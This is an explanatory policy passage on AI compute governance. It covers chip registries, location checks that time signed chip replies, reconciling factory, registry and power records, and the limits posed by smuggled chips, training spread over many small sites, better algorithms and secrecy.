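A rating of "high" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. A regulator could probably open a chip registry within a year, but filling it would be harder. Fewer than 20 factories make new cutting-edge AI chips, but millions of older ones are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

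The proposals concentrate on chips and say less about power capacity and deployment timing:

| Proposal | Chips | Power capacity | Operational date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's monitoring plan | Recorded | Not recorded | Partly: snapshots show when a chip was training |
| Chip registry | Recorded, with owner and location | Not recorded | Not recorded; only transfers and moves |
| Data center registry | Not its main purpose | Used as a threshold | Not recorded |
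| Location checks on chips | Confirms chips already registered | Not recorded | Partly: a chip has to be on to reply |

A chip registry could show that a company had received 100,000 chips but not whether it had the electricity to run them. Recording each site's IT power and operational date would require only two more fields.

### Checking what owners declare

The simplest check compares the registry with the makers' production records:

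chips made = makers' stock + chips registered to owners + retired chips + chips unaccounted for

If many chips are unaccounted for, some are in transit, somebody has made a mistake, or somebody is hiding chips. This check works only if factories report their full output. To detect underreporting, Sastry and colleagues suggest putting instruments on manufacturing equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

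Inspectors can also check whether the site's meter readings or cooling equipment match the power its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection of large clusters, but found no published study of how often it would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

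Inspectors could visit a site and check a random sample of the identifiers in the registry. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number checked)

If 5 per cent of the declared chips are missing, checking a random sample of 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the sample has to be about 300. Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to tampered chips. They calculate that testing one chip in every thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. But sampling the registry can't reveal chips that were never in it. To find those, inspectors would have to count everything in the building or watch what goes in and out.

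Location verification would let a regulator check where chips are between visits. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

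An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. To fake a nearer location, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and use it on another computer close to the server. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against a capable government with physical access to the chip. Designing better-protected chips would probably take at least two years, and replacing a large part of the existing stock would take longer.

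As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips under US export controls. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill would not create a general chip registry, and it does not cover power or operational dates. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations.

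### When the records disagree

Suppose an operator has bought only H100s and runs them at one site. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the power needed per chip. The factory's records show 150,000 chips shipped to the operator. The operator has registered 100,000 as installed, 20,000 as stored in a warehouse and 5,000 as scrapped, so 25,000 are unaccounted for.

The site's electricity meter has shown a peak of 210 MW. An H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, and the operator reports a peak PUE of 1.2:

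- expected power: 100,000 × 1,453 W × 1.2 = 174 MW
- unexplained power: 210 − 174 = 36 MW
- chips that would explain it: 36 MW ÷ (1,453 W × 1.2) = about 20,000

The three sources now imply three different totals:

| Evidence | H100s shipped or held |
|---|---|
| Factory records | 150,000 |
| Operator's declarations | 125,000 |
| Declarations plus the chips implied by the site's power | about 145,000 |

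The power figure suggests that most of the missing chips are at the site, but doesn't prove it. If the peak PUE were 1.4, the declared chips would need 203 MW, and the excess would be enough for only about 3,000 more. Ordinary servers could also be using the extra electricity. But chips rarely all run at full power at once, so there could be more than 20,000 undeclared chips.

An inspection can settle the question. Suppose inspectors count 119,000 chips at the site and find the warehouse and scrap records correct, which leaves 6,000 missing. Shipping papers show that 4,000 of those left the factory last week and haven't arrived, so the regulator is now looking for 2,000 chips instead of 25,000. Meter readings can also help show when the undeclared chips started running. If peak power draw rose from 174 to 210 MW in August, they probably started then.

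The operator may simply have been slow to update its entries. But the regulator knew that 2,000 chips were missing only because of the factory's records, and the power reading gave it more reason to look at this site.

### Smuggled and older chips

Shavit acknowledges that governments may be unable to find many of the chips already sold or equip them with the security features his plan needs. Smuggled chips pose the same problem, and a registry would list them under their last lawful owner, if it listed them at all.

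He replies that older chips matter less as newer ones improve. Suppose a registry had recorded every new chip since the end of 2025 but none of the older ones. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the untracked chips would make up 38 per cent of it after one year and 15 per cent after two, even if none wore out. A falling share helps if the aim is to know who could train the most capable model. It helps much less with a fixed limit on training, because the untracked chips would still amount to roughly 20 million H100e.

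Location checks would make smuggling new chips harder. A reply from the wrong country would reveal a smuggled chip, and Rahman argues that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped replying at once. A few unresponsive chips would be weak evidence of smuggling, because chips also break.

### Training spread over many small sites

Registries and reporting rules often exempt small clusters, so a developer could try to avoid them by splitting a training run across many sites that are each too small to register. This used to be impractical because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

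Rahman modelled how much training a well-funded developer could do in about two years using sites that each have at most 16 H100e and a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The 16 H100e limit comes from a treaty that Scher and others proposed in 2025, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Rahman is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart also worked on their report.

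| Training operations | Rule with this threshold | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | about 75,000 H100s | $3.8 billion |

A site with sixteen H100s needs only about 23 kilowatts of IT power, so a data center registry with a 1 MW threshold would miss all such sites. In the largest case, the sites would together use about 109 MW, as much as a large data center, but no single building would stand out in a satellite image.

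Rahman estimates that training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much when the work is spread across sites as when it is done in one place. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations across thousands of sites would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The estimates for the larger runs are uncertain. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half of the lowest threshold in the table. Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency estimates to thousands of sites from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The evidence that developers could evade the treaty's limit is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they could evade California's is much weaker.

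Rahman mainly proposes tracking chips wherever they are, with a registry and location checks. He rates this combination as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. He would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Older A100s have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can hold 50 of them, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, and stay below a limit based on speed alone. The memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations by about half.

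A registry would have to be almost complete to expose the smaller runs by itself. The 544 chips in the second row are about 0.003 per cent of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the 2,000 chips still missing in the worked example would be more than enough for that run. For runs of this size, a regulator would depend more on whistleblowers and financial records. The large number of sites would help the regulator, because each site needs people to install and maintain the equipment. The largest case would need 0.4 per cent of all the chips sold, and a good registry might reveal that many missing chips.

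### Better algorithms

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Rahman uses an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. On Rahman's figures, the dispersed hardware for it would cost about $2 million instead of $31 million.

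Sastry and colleagues reply that the same improvements also help the companies with the most compute, so the most capable models should still come from a few large developers. Rules for frontier models could therefore keep working even as older capabilities spread. This argument is weaker if a fixed level of capability is dangerous. Some specialised models also already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

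Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rules, including some with harmless projects. A registry that only counts chips would stay accurate even as algorithms improved, but its exemption for small clusters would need the same regular review.

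### Secrecy

A registry would put information that companies now keep private in one place. Sastry and colleagues point out that this would attract commercial and foreign spies. Employees who moved from the regulator to a competitor could also take some of the information with them.

Some proposals reduce intrusion by collecting less information. A location check can confirm that a chip is in the right country without revealing its address. Under Shavit's plan, inspectors would test a training record without seeing the data or the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing inspectors' cameras only at the chips, to show whether anyone adds or removes them. A registry of owners and locations doesn't require access to the developer's code, so it is much less intrusive than checking what the chips are doing.

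Military sites are harder to include. A government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors count chips in a building used for intelligence work, but if it can exempt any site it calls military, it can put undeclared chips there. Defenders of inspections point to nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia let each other inspect missile sites. Secrecy also has risks. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap," when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own. Wrong estimates of a rival's compute could have a similar effect.

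### The power of the registrar

Whoever runs the registry would know who owns the chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government could use this information against its opponents, and that large companies could influence the rules to keep out smaller competitors. They present the registry as an option to study and want questions about privacy and misuse answered before anyone sets it up.

They propose limiting the danger by excluding consumer hardware and small users, regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover, and giving owners legal safeguards. For an international registry, Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of member states should staff or monitor the body in charge, so that no country controls it alone.

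The registrar's power also depends on what else the system can do. A list of chips and owners doesn't let anyone switch a chip off. Some proposals would add that ability by making chips stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. This could stop illegal training runs, but a corrupt official or a hacker who controlled the licences could also shut down AI systems at hospitals and banks. A government that wants only better information can adopt the registry and the location checks without the licences.
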